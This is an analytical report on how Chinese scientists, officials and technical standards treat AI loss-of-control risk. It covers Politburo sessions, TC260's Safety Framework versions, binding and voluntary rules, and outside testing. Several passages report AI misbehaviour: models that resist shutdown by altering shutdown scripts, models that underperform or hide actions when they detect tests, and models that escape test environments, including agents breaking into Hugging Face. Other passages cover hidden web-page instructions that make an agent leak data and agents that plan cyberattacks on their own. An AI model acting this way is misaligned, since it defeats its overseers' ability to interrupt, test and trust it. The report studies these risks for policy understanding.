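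Yao is the most outspoken of them. In Shanghai in July 2024 he compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than people, and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) quotes this speech and notes that Xi has sent Yao a public letter praising his scientific work. The letter shows that Xi respects Yao, but not that he shares Yao's fears about AI.

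Zhang has compared AI to nuclear technology and wondered whether humankind would have been better off not discovering uranium and radium. Zeng, who told the UN Security Council about the risk of extinction, has said that a future superintelligence may see humans the way humans see ants. Xue is a scholar of technology policy. He, Yao and their co-authors warned in their joint article of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems".

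Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three other prominent researchers, offers a good reason to doubt that Chinese experts talk about AI risks mainly to reassure foreigners. Most of the three researchers' remarks were in Chinese, and many were speeches to Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad. Chinese experts seldom contradict Party policy in public, but they have considerable freedom on questions that the leaders have not settled. The essay acknowledges that some of them may talk about AI safety partly to be counted among the world's far-sighted technologists.

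Other Chinese experts think the danger is distant. One of them, Gao Wen, a dean at Peking University, has had unusually good access to the leadership and lectured to the Politburo on AI in 2018. In 2021 he and his colleagues published a paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental task a person can. They wrote that if such a system improved itself until it far surpassed people, "the default result will inevitably be catastrophic" without sufficient countermeasures. Yet at the same 2024 conference where Yao spoke of elimination, Gao described AGI as a distant possibility. These views are compatible, but an official who held both would see little reason to act quickly.

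The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, reached a similar judgement. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT researchers gave loss of control over AGI a "medium-low priority" because the harm would be very severe but was unlikely in the near term. They gave higher priority to data leaks from chatbots in some industries. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* lists Mei Hong, a professor at Peking University, among the policy elites who warn of excessive hype about large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Singer and colleagues consider experts who worry about catastrophe a minority in Chinese AI policy.

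### From a ministry committee to the Third Plenum

The scientists' concern first appeared clearly in policy in September 2021, when the science ministry's expert committee, chaired by Xue, issued ethical norms that included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Xi's 2023 Initiative contained almost the same words, and he used them again in Shanghai in July 2026.

The best-documented link between the scientists and Xi is the committee, which was chaired by a scholar who has warned of catastrophe. Its wording later appeared in Xi's own texts, but officials may have adopted the phrase without sharing the fear that prompted it.

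Senior Party leaders had long said that AI should be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". Sheehan thinks the context suggested they meant national security and sovereign control over the technology. The Party's national security meeting of May 30, 2023 fits that pattern. It took place on the same day the extinction statement was released, so the participants were very unlikely to be responding to that warning. The meeting is also weak evidence that they were listening to Yao or Zeng.

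According to Sheehan's 2024 account of how elite opinion changed, a few prominent scientists raised the danger around 2020, while regulators concentrated on online content. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 led to open discussion of the subject. Yao spoke about it more often and more urgently, and in June 2023 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory, devoted a full day of a conference to it. China signed the Bletchley Declaration that November, but Sheehan did not treat this as proof of concern, because signing imposed no new duties and Chinese officials feared exclusion from international rule-making.

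Sheehan attached more weight to the Third Plenum of July 2024, a meeting where the Party's leaders set economic and social policy for the next five years. In the official English translation of their decision, they promised to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". He translates this more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system".

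Because the clause is so short, he looked for clues in the text around it. The leaders had put it in a passage on public security, after food and drug safety, biosecurity and cybersecurity, and had covered AI-generated content in another section. He concluded that they were thinking of large-scale threats to public safety, not censorship.

That inference is reasonable, but the official explanations that followed were mixed. One listed risks to jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations". In the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, a provincial official called for research into "frontier safety technology", which is much closer to what the scientists wanted.

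Nobody has shown that the scientists led to the clause's inclusion. Yao's speech in Shanghai came only weeks before the plenum, probably too late to affect a text that takes months to draft. His earlier warnings may have helped, but no official seems to have credited them publicly.

Another study, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024), shows how little Chinese leaders had said by then. Wasil and Durgin searched in Chinese for terms such as "existential risk" and compiled statements by experts and officials, then did the same for the United States. They found that experts in both countries worried about AI escaping human control. Because they looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks and did not try to be comprehensive, their collection cannot show how common such views were.

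Almost all the stark warnings in Wasil and Durgin's Chinese material came from academics. The passages they quoted from Xi's 2023 Initiative were about testing, open-source technology and fair access. A standards committee came closest to an official warning when it advised companies to be careful with models that can deceive people or copy themselves. Since then, Xi himself has spoken of loss of control, and China now has the national AI safety body that Wasil and Durgin found it lacked.

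### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Eight Chinese institutions launched that body, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), in February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Xue introduced it and Yao gave the keynote speech. According to Concordia AI, the founders were:

- Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, where Zeng works;
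- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute;
- CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development, both think tanks with government ties.

Singer and colleagues interviewed dozens of people for their study of the association. They trace the idea to late 2023, when Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes. Several Chinese experts wanted an equivalent, and groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed for the role. Creating a network meant the government did not have to choose among them.

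In Paris, the founders went further than Chinese diplomats had in any of their main statements on AI. They circulated a document about AI systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", and said the world should be able to stop dangerous models from spreading or operating. In the English version they asked for "early warning thresholds" for such systems, which suggests a measurable limit, while in the Chinese version they asked only for early warning (预警).

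The association had few means of acting on these ideas. As of June 2025 it appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, whereas Britain's institute had started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. Some of the association's members test AI models, but the association itself does not. Its website was only in English, and its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

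Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who publicly championed the association, said it had government support, but it is unclear which part of the government supported it. Singer and colleagues think the leadership backed it mainly to take part in international discussions. This seems right, because letting respected professors speak for China in Paris gave the government representation among the safety institutes without putting any new burden on Chinese companies. CnAISDA is therefore weak evidence of official concern, and better evidence of the scientists' skill in winning official backing for a subject that most of their colleagues thought less urgent.

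### The Politburo study sessions

Scientists sometimes address China's top leaders directly. The Politburo holds regular "collective study sessions", at which an outside expert lectures, the members discuss the subject and Xi gives a speech. The public usually sees only a summary.

In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a specialist in computer vision, gave the lecture at the Politburo's second session on AI. Xi said that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges", and called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Specialists disagreed in DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* about whether this showed the scientists' influence.

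Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thought the scientists' warnings had reached the leadership. As part of his evidence, he traced Xi's description of AI as a "global public good" to statements by international scientists. In 2024 Xue had led the drafting of a report, "AI *Safety* as Global Public Goods", which urged governments to fund and share tools for assessing risk. Xi applied the phrase to AI itself, so if he borrowed it from the scientists, he seems to have used it to argue for sharing the technology rather than safety research.

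Helen Toner of Georgetown University was struck by how little the Party's message had changed. The summary did not mention large language models or AGI, and the choice of an "old-school" researcher as lecturer suggested to her that the Politburo had no special interest in either. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI found a whole paragraph on safety unusual for such a document, but thought Xi was putting more emphasis on existing policy rather than changing its direction.

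Toner's argument based on the choice of lecturer now looks weaker, because three months after lecturing the Politburo, Zheng warned that people could lose control of AI that repeatedly improves itself, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that year's Shanghai conference. It is not publicly known whether he had told the Politburo the same thing. Singer and colleagues had proposed that conference as an early test of CnAISDA's influence at home. CnAISDA did poorly on that test, since the Action Plan published there did not mention loss of control.

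The next relevant session, on January 30, 2026, was about "future industries", a term Chinese planners use for emerging fields such as quantum technology and fusion power. In the official summary, which appears in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo, Xi Jinping* (2026), Xi said only that officials should "guard against related risks". The Party journal *Qiushi* printed the full speech in its June 1 issue, according to CGTN (2026), and Huanqiu reproduced the text. In it, Xi again called for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, but this time he named the risks they should address: technological loss of control (技术失控), ethical failures and misuse of data.

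Official summaries can leave out the very words outsiders are looking for, so the omission of AGI from the April 2025 summary is only weak evidence that nobody raised it.

Yu Xiaohui of CAICT gave the January lecture. This is weak evidence that CnAISDA, which CAICT helped to found, was the source of Xi's new phrase, because CAICT's own researchers had not treated loss of control as urgent and nobody has published what Yu said about it.

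Xi may also have heard the idea from security officials. In February 2025 he had led another Politburo session, on public security, that placed AI safety alongside disaster prevention and food safety. By then, a think tank close to the security services had called AI safety a key area of work for the next five years, though it also considered falling behind other countries in AI a danger. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, an expert at a leading national security think tank later warned explicitly that humans could lose control over AI.

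This route was partly connected to the scientists. Researchers at Zhongguancun Laboratory, a national laboratory, quoted Hinton and a statement from the International Dialogues in a journal that a government cybersecurity agency oversees. The link is documented because these security experts named their sources.

### Did better AI persuade them instead?

Chinese officials could have become worried about AI just by watching it improve, without warnings from scientists. Sheehan partly accepts this explanation. In a May 2026 ChinaTalk interview, *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, he said that Chinese thinking had changed "largely in response to the development of the technology". He added that groups within China had also raised the issue and gained some traction with the leadership.

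Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, writing in DigiChina's collection on Xi's Shanghai speech, puts more emphasis on China's own progress. She argues that officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged. Now that these models are close to the frontier, leaders have reason to show foreign customers and governments that they take the risks seriously. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, likewise find that Beijing has shifted its balance between control and growth as its view of China's technological strength and economic position has changed. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down will China follow suit* (2026) cites a Stanford University index in which the gap between the best American and Chinese models had almost disappeared by March 2026.

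The dates do not fit this explanation perfectly. The leadership called for AI safety oversight in July 2024, when, by Sheehan's account, it was acutely worried about falling further behind. That September, China's Safety Framework described AI that might copy itself and seek power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). DeepSeek-R1, the model that convinced much of the world that China could compete at the frontier, came out four months later.

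Anthropic's Mythos, whose hacking ability alarmed officials in Washington in spring 2026, cannot have given Xi the idea of technological loss of control, because he had already spoken of it in January. But the model may have made him more willing to discuss it. On July 8 he called AI an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword", and Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes a shift in his tone from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong".

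Mythos also seems to have frightened Chinese officials for a different reason. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September 2026 that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure. His published warning is about what American models could do to China, not about a machine that nobody controls. In May, Sheehan had heard conflicting accounts of the reaction in Beijing. Some officials apparently saw Mythos as one more cybersecurity problem they could handle, while others seemed shaken.

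Officials had drawn similarly practical lessons from OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks for users. In March 2026, the national cybersecurity response team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make OpenClaw leak data, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

Officials learn about hacking and leaks from experience of this kind. That experience does not readily explain why Chinese experts were writing in 2024 about AI that seeks power for itself, an idea researchers had developed in theory long before. Giving scientists all the credit would be too simple, though, because ChatGPT had also led Yao and his colleagues to speak up more.

 

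Most likely, better AI models determined when the leaders paid attention, and scientists supplied much of the language about losing control. Real incidents may now matter more than theory. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had escaped their confines broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and in August the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British test environment.

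Who gives the warning also matters. Beijing has dismissed some warnings about AI as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back, according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026). Officials would find it harder to dismiss a warning from a Tsinghua professor whom Xi has praised.

The scientists have not settled the argument within the government. Sheehan asked people involved in the 2025 revision of the Safety Framework what its new passages on misuse and loss of control meant. They told him the subject was on the agenda but they did not yet know what they thought about it. But in early 2026 a new working group began to draft technical standards for AI safety, led by Zhou Bowen, the head of Shanghai AI Laboratory, who has argued that safety research should advance as fast as AI's capabilities.

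## What China's domestic safety documents say about loss of control

Chinese technical officials give domestic companies a more detailed account of loss of control than Chinese diplomats give foreign governments. Their main text on the subject is the AI Safety Governance Framework (the Safety Framework), a guide to AI risks and ways to reduce them, published every September since 2024. The latest version discusses models that deceive their testers and refuse to shut down, and whether self-improving AI could develop beyond human control.

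A domestic text like this is better evidence of concern than a speech at the UN, because a regulator has little to gain by warning Chinese companies about a danger it thinks is imaginary, while diplomats benefit from sounding responsible to foreigners. The evidence is still mixed, because other Chinese documents treat loss of control as a distant problem or leave it out, and "control" has several meanings in these texts.

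### Who writes the Safety Framework, and what force it has

The Safety Framework comes from National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which writes many of China's technical standards for AI. TC260 works under the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. It brought in research laboratories, universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei for version 2.0, as Sheehan and Singer explain in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025). The official announcement of version 3.0, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), lists the regulator's own data and technology centre among its contributors.

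The Framework is guidance, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law. But regulators can still use it as a yardstick for judging companies, Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told state television (杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). For example, if an AI agent deleted a firm's customer records, an inspector could ask whether the firm had limited the agent's permissions as the Framework advises, even if no law mentions agents. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the regulator has come to prefer this method. After issuing rules on generative AI, it did not rush to make further binding rules, and it keeps its influence through TC260's yearly updates.

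TC260 then turns parts of the Framework into technical standards precise enough to test a product against. Four months after version 1.0, it published a draft list of the standards needed to implement it. By October 2025, some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organizations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to move from guidance to binding standards much faster than the United States, which has had a similar voluntary framework since 2023.

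The most serious risks are sometimes dropped in that process. In September 2025, a week after version 2.0, TC260 issued guidelines for classifying and responding to AI emergencies. According to Concordia AI, the guidelines did not explicitly address frontier risks, although a model escaping its operators would seem to be an obvious emergency. The work of the new standards group under Zhou Bowen may better show whether such risks will be covered. Concordia AI is watching whether, and when, that group updates the list of planned standards.

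TC260 also has foreign readers in mind. It publishes an official English translation of the Framework. According to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), from a European project that follows Chinese standards, TC260 presented the first version as a way to carry out Xi's 2023 Initiative and build consensus among governments, companies and researchers. Sheehan and Singer still conclude that the main audience is domestic. TC260 released version 2.0 at China's annual cybersecurity week, a domestic event, when it could have waited a week for the UN General Assembly. China instead presented a vague plan for spreading AI at the UN meetings.

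TC260 released version 3.0 on September 14, 2026, during cybersecurity week, as it had the earlier versions on September 9, 2024, and September 15, 2025. That schedule is enough to explain the timing, though the release also came shortly before Xi met President Trump, and Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, discussed what version 3.0 revealed ahead of that meeting. The drafters could still have chosen some of the wording with Washington in mind.

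### How the warnings changed between 2024 and 2026

| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophic risks** | AI that copies itself and seeks power; help for people who want nuclear, biological or chemical weapons | The same two dangers, plus criminals who turn open-weight models into malicious ones | Models that deceive testers, refuse to shut down or launch cyberattacks on their own; AI that improves itself |
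| **How specific** | Brief, and loss of control is a future possibility | Explains how terrorists might get weapons knowledge from a model | Describes reported incidents |
| **Countermeasures** | Tracing what people use AI for; emergency controls in critical sectors | Keeping weapons data out of training; human final decisions; circuit breakers and "one-click control" | Monitoring, early warning and emergency response; repeated testing; a risk management framework for AI agents |

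The main change in version 2.0 is that it explains how a catastrophe might begin. It warns that extremists and terrorists could get knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons through a model's "retrieval-augmented generation capabilities", its ability to look up documents and use them in an answer. A person with little training could then ask one system for help instead of having to find and understand many scattered papers. Its remedy is to keep sensitive material out of the training data, which should help with what a model has memorized but does little about documents the model finds later.

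They offered even less on open-weight models. They warned that such models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, but proposed only that developers assess more carefully how flaws spread from one model to another. Sheehan and Singer call this proposal unsatisfying but think the warning is significant, because China's government had generally supported open models.

Version 2.0 called for people to keep "the final decision-making authority" to guard against loss of control. It also called for "circuit breakers" in extreme situations, which stop a system automatically when it crosses a set limit. Hong Yanqing, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in an official explainer that one of the new version's most important updates was bringing existential risks into policy considerations. However, version 2.0 listed nearly thirty risks without showing which ones the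 Party's leaders cared about most.

### Self-improvement and deception in version 3.0

*Recursive self-improvement* is a process in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build even better AI. If each round takes less time than the last, people may not finish testing one model before the next arrives. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says in its preface that AI already shows signs of this kind of acceleration. It calls for "attention and vigilance" (关注和警惕) about whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed what people can foresee and control.

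This is a striking sentence in an official Chinese document, but it raises the possibility without predicting it, and the preface sets no limit on using AI to develop AI. A company that read only this passage would learn that the regulator was worried, but not what the company should change.

The passage on deception is much more concrete. Under the heading "behaviour deviates from expectations", TC260 warns that a model pursuing a task may break rules, obtain permissions and outside resources without authorization, and get around security measures. It may even deceive the people evaluating it, hide its real abilities or refuse users' instructions. The drafters add a box of cases, which they credit to industry reports without naming the models:

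- Some models carried on with a task after a user ordered them to shut down, in some cases by altering or disabling the shutdown script.
- Some models noticed that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result.
- Some models broke out of an isolated test environment and into real outside systems in order to raise their scores.

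The last case resembles what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July 2026, two months before TC260 published the text. A model that has learned to finish its tasks may treat the off switch as an obstacle. The model did not need to hate people or want power in any of the three cases.

These cases cast doubt on the remedies in version 2.0, because one-click control works only if the model does not interfere with it, and the models in these cases did interfere. The document describing them acknowledges that such behaviour creates new challenges for people's ability to control and interrupt AI and for the validity of safety tests.

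The point about tests may matter more, since China's approach depends heavily on them. Li Yangchun, of a research academy that helped draft version 3.0, describes a system in which companies assess themselves, outside testers verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. A model that recognizes tests and behaves better during them could pass all three stages. Testers would need a way to detect this, such as comparing the model's behavior in tests with records of its behavior with real users.

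In a later passage, TC260 applies the same worry to hacking. An agent with a legitimate task might form its own plan to attack a computer system and carry it out, possibly causing a large incident without warning. TC260 also covers the more familiar danger of a criminal telling an AI to attack someone.

The principle in version 3.0 headed "preventing loss of control" (防范失控) follows Xi's Shanghai speech of that July almost word for word. Officials would have included those words whatever they thought of them. The cases of deception go well beyond the speech, so they are better evidence of what the technical officials believe.

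The document also calls for research into shared rules for "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险), a term that does not appear in the 2023 Initiative. The same sentence describes promoting innovation and development as the "first priority" (第一要务).

### Inherent, application and secondary risks

Xi distinguished in Shanghai between "inherent and secondary risks", and Rebecca Arcesati took this as a hint that he had more than misuse in mind. The Safety Framework is the best guide to what Chinese officials mean by those terms. Wen says version 1.0 concentrated on inherent risks and risks in application, and version 2.0 added secondary ones. TC260 keeps all of these classes in version 3.0:

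- **Inherent risks (内生)** come from weaknesses in models, algorithms, data or computing equipment. A chatbot that invents a court case has a flaw of this kind, as does a model that hides its abilities from a tester.
- **Application risks (应用)** arise when people use AI badly or maliciously, or when a system fails at work. A warehouse robot might misread its sensors and injure someone.
- **Secondary risks (衍生)** are AI's wider effects on society, culture, ethics and the environment. Version 2.0 included falling demand for traditional labour.

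TC260 places loss of control in more than one class of risk. It lists deception and refusal to shut down under inherent risks, but in its introduction to the classification it lists AI "escaping human control" among the secondary risks. It seems to treat bad behaviour by a particular model as a technical defect, and a general loss of human control as a possible consequence of such defects for society.

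Xi's mention of inherent risks is therefore weaker evidence of concern about loss of control than it first appears, because the phrase could refer to a model that deceives its makers or equally to biased training data. The phrase does suggest that his speechwriters were drawing on the technical officials' vocabulary.

The inherent class also includes a supply-chain risk that comes from foreign governments' decisions, such as an American ban on chip sales, rather than from weaknesses in Chinese models. TC260 accuses "individual countries" of using technological monopolies and export controls to cut off AI supplies. The grievance against the United States thus appears in technical documents as well as speeches, here within a few pages of warnings that an American safety researcher could have written.

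### Documents that treat loss of control as less urgent

In November 2025, two months after version 2.0, the state-affiliated think tank CAICT published a 58-page report on AI safety that gave loss of control "medium-low priority". CAICT's researchers proposed ranking harms by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology involved. They gave the highest priority to severe dangers that were already likely with current systems.

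Loss of control scored high on severity but low on the other two measures, according to Concordia AI. The researchers still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

This is a reasonable way to allocate a safety budget, but it works less well for catastrophes. People can repair the damage from a data leak and learn from it, but they might not get a second chance if they lost control of a very capable AI. It could therefore make sense to spend heavily on preventing that even while it is still unlikely. Ranking the danger low until the technology matures could also leave too little time to prepare.

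CAICT's own tests focused on attack code, using 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of the outputs could cause real harm without any changes. The researchers rated two models high risk and nine medium. They noted that foreign tests tend to focus on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests concentrate on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values.

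The ranking soon became a poor guide to CAICT's work. In February 2026, CAICT released a new version of its safety benchmark, a standard set of tests for AI models. The new version added tests for deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Chinese companies could register for that year's evaluations, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. CAICT may not have changed its mind about the odds, since testing for a danger is one way to monitor it.

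The government's white paper on arms control, also from November 2025, takes a narrower view of catastrophic misuse. It describes the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals, which have both civilian and military uses, as "increasingly prominent". A model might, for example, suggest a new poison to someone who asked it for a pesticide. But the paper's sections on nuclear, biological and cyber weapons do not mention dangers from AI, although TC260 had warned of such dangers with nuclear and biological weapons two months earlier.

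Concordia AI plausibly suggests that the authors may have wanted to publicize a workshop China had recently held on this subject with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Other Chinese government bodies had mentioned biological and nuclear risks, so the omission is weak evidence that officials had dismissed them. By September 2026, *AI Safety in China* had reported that the country's AI regulator had flagged both biological risks and loss of control.

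Experts close to the regulator had already gone further. In November 2025, a committee of the World Internet Conference, which the regulator organizes, published a report on dangers to "even human survival". The report, led by Zeng Yi and the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, proposed international emergency procedures that could include suspending risky experiments and stopping a model's deployment. The official summaries of the conference's main sessions did not address AI safety. Concordia AI concluded from this that experts, and not yet top politicians, were driving the discussion.

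State media also toned down version 3.0. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a broadcaster's article for the general public, quotes an official from the regulator's technology centre, who says more work is needed on polluted training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the protection of personal information. The article doesn't mention deception, self-improving AI or loss of control. Most Chinese companies use AI without training frontier models, so the article may just cover what they need to know. But if the government wanted to alarm the public about runaway AI, it could have used this article to do so.

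### What "control" means in each text

A Chinese official who wants AI to be "controllable" (可控) could be asking for an off switch, a censored chatbot or a domestic supply of chips. The table separates seven things that people might lose control of. Some passages do not use the word, but each addresses a concern that Chinese officials and writers use it to discuss.

| What people want to control | Passage that best supports this meaning | What losing control would look like |
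|---|---|---|
| **An AI system's own behaviour** | Version 3.0 on deception and refusal to shut down | A model disables the script that should switch it off |
| **The pace of AI progress** | Version 3.0 on recursive self-improvement | New models arrive before anyone has tested the old ones |
| **Access to the system** | Version 3.0 on hijacked AI agents | A thief takes over a company's agent and sends himself money |
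| **Dangerous knowledge** | Version 2.0 on weapons; the white paper on chemicals | A terrorist learns to make a nerve agent |
| **What AI tells the public** | Version 3.0 on training data that leads to illegal output | A chatbot repeats a banned account of a political event |
| **Technology supplies** | Version 3.0 on export controls | A foreign government cuts off chips or software |
| **People's own judgment and power** | The July 2026 essay in the Party's theory journal | A judge signs rulings that AI has written without reading the evidence |

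The first two rows are closest to what the scientists fear. The passage on deception is the clearest, because it is about people's ability to interrupt a system, which neither censorship nor domestically made chips would restore. The passage on self-improvement is more ambiguous. The concern could be a machine with its own goals, or simply a technology that changes too fast for regulators.

Searching the documents for the phrase "loss of control" can be misleading. Version 2.0 warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, meaning that the knowledge could reach the wrong people. A perfectly obedient model could cause this by answering a terrorist's question.

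Stock phrases are even less informative. The announcement of version 3.0 on Xinhua's website promises to ensure AI is "safe and controllable" (安全可控), which could refer to almost any row of the table. In CAICT's tests of coding models, "controllable risk" is the best grade, better than "low risk", and just means that the danger is manageable. The arms control white paper calls for "controllable military applications" and for keeping weapon systems under human control, so "controllable" there probably means that a person should remain in charge of the weapon.

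The Party's concern with political control can also overlap with the scientists' concern. Sheehan and Singer observe that AI that escaped human control would also escape the Party's control. A government that insists on its own authority therefore has a self-interested but sincere reason to fear a model that nobody can control. The overlap is limited because a model could avoid every banned political topic and still deceive the engineers who test it.

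The theory journal's essay points to a different kind of loss, arguing that people must preserve their own judgment and power. Version 2.0 similarly warns that reliance on AI could erode people's capacity for independent learning and research. Even if AI systems worked well, people could hand over one decision after another until they no longer knew how to take those decisions back. A hospital or court could still switch its AI off, but it might not dare to if its staff had forgotten how to work without it.

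## Whether China's conduct at home matches its words

If Chinese leaders feared losing control of AI, they would have reason to make rules against it, fund work on preventing it and hold back models that might cause it. They have done a little of each. China's binding rules mostly govern the content AI produces for the public, while its measures on catastrophic risk are mostly voluntary. The clearest restraint of 2026 came from a company, Z.ai, which in August announced a model with strong hacking skills and delayed publishing its weights on safety grounds.

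### What is binding, voluntary or only proposed

Since 2023, interim measures on generative AI have required companies to put a chatbot through a security assessment and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering it to the Chinese public. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that the measures focus on prohibited, harmful or politically sensitive material. The State Council told regulators to keep their bans narrow and to avoid deterring well-meant innovation.

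Chinese developers still find the rules burdensome, so the government is evidently willing to make their work harder when it cares enough about a danger. It has also banned AI partners for minors, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. But contacts close to the regulators told Alvin Wang Graylin that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. He found that officials paid comparatively little attention to people using AI to make weapons, and that loss of control was largely absent from companies' priorities.

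The rules also don't cover the stages at which a dangerous model would first appear. In a 2025 *Science* article, leading Chinese legal experts and staff from Alibaba and DeepSeek explained that regulation concentrates on companies that provide AI services. According to Concordia AI's summary of the article, the rules exempt scientific research and open-sourcing models. A laboratory could therefore build a model that deceives its testers, use it for its own research and publish its weights, all without the registration that a public chatbot needs.

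| Measure | Legal force | Does it reach catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| **Registration of public AI services** | Binding | Barely; it is mostly about content |
| **Ethics review of AI research** | Binding | Perhaps, if reviewers treat such research as high-risk |
| **AI article in the Cybersecurity Law** | Law, but with no new duties for developers | Only through a general promise to monitor risks |
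| **Emergency response guidelines** | Voluntary | Only through brief references to cyberattacks |
| **Company safety commitments** | Voluntary | As far as each company chooses |
| **Model export controls** | Draft of October 2026 | Cyberattacks, but not loss of control |
| **Expert drafts of an AI law** | Proposals | Only if legislators adopt the idea |

The Cybersecurity Law's article on AI is less important than it sounds. China's legislature added it as Article 20 in October 2025, in the chapter on support and promotion. It commits the government to supplying data and computing power, improving ethics guidelines and strengthening risk monitoring. Officials could cite it to request funding, but could not use it to fine a company for releasing a dangerous model.

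TC260's emergency guidelines largely omit frontier risks. They cover three kinds of incident: harmful content, data leaks or corruption, and cyberattacks. There are four levels of severity, and one example of the highest is AI misinformation on a scale that threatens national security. Concordia AI still sees some value in the guidelines, because a response team, regular drills and a way to alert regulators could also help a company in a worse emergency.

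Concordia AI reports that 17 Chinese companies had endorsed a set of AI Safety Commitments by early 2025, and that 13 have signed separate commitments on AI agents. The companies risk little by making these promises, since one that broke its word might lose some reputation but would not pay a fine.

The regulation on ethics review may matter more. An early draft asked institutions to set up ethics committees only "where conditions permit", and officials removed that loophole from the final text. High-risk projects need a second review by experts, and the service centre that did the first review cannot do the second. A committee could use these powers to question an experiment on self-improving AI. Concordia AI expects the regulation's effect to depend on details that officials have yet to settle.

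China has no general AI law. Scholars have written several model laws, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered new expert drafts in October 2026, but these have no legal force unless the legislature takes them up. Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan, who led the two best-known drafting groups, co-wrote the *Science* article, which acknowledged "extreme risks" from the misuse of open-source models and recommended "a more cautious approach" to frontier models. This suggests that a law written by these experts would at least mention catastrophic risk.

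Zhang denies that legislation has stalled. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*, she argues that lawmakers can add AI provisions to existing laws, for example by revising the traffic law to cover assisted driving. That works well for cars, which already have regulators, driving tests and insurers, but it is less clear which existing law should apply to a model that hides its abilities.

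### What outside testers have found

Concordia AI runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tests leading Chinese and foreign models for risks involving cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. For each area, the testers measure what a model can do and how safely it behaves, then combine the results into a risk index. A model that becomes better at hacking but refuses more requests to hack might therefore keep the same score.

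*10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reports results from 2025 for models from 15 developers. Within a year, the highest risk index reached by any model so far rose by 50 percent for loss of control, 38 percent for biology, 31 percent for cyberattacks and 17 percent for chemistry. Because this measure tracks only the highest index so far, it can rise even if most models become safer, and it can never fall.

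Chinese companies accounted for only part of this increase. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, showed sharp increases in loss-of-control risk. DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax had early spikes in risk in the other three areas and then improved, while Tencent's Hunyuan became much riskier in biology. Risk stayed low throughout for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models.

In the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse had improved but safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched a second version of the platform on July 19, and in August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold as multiple models crossed a key threshold. Because the platform had just changed, it would be unwise to add this increase to the percentages from 2025.

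China's rules may help explain the split. Companies that must teach a chatbot to refuse forbidden political questions can use similar training to make it refuse requests for attack code. That training does much less to prevent loss of control, where the danger comes from what a model does without being asked. The rules cannot be the whole explanation, because the platform also covers American models.

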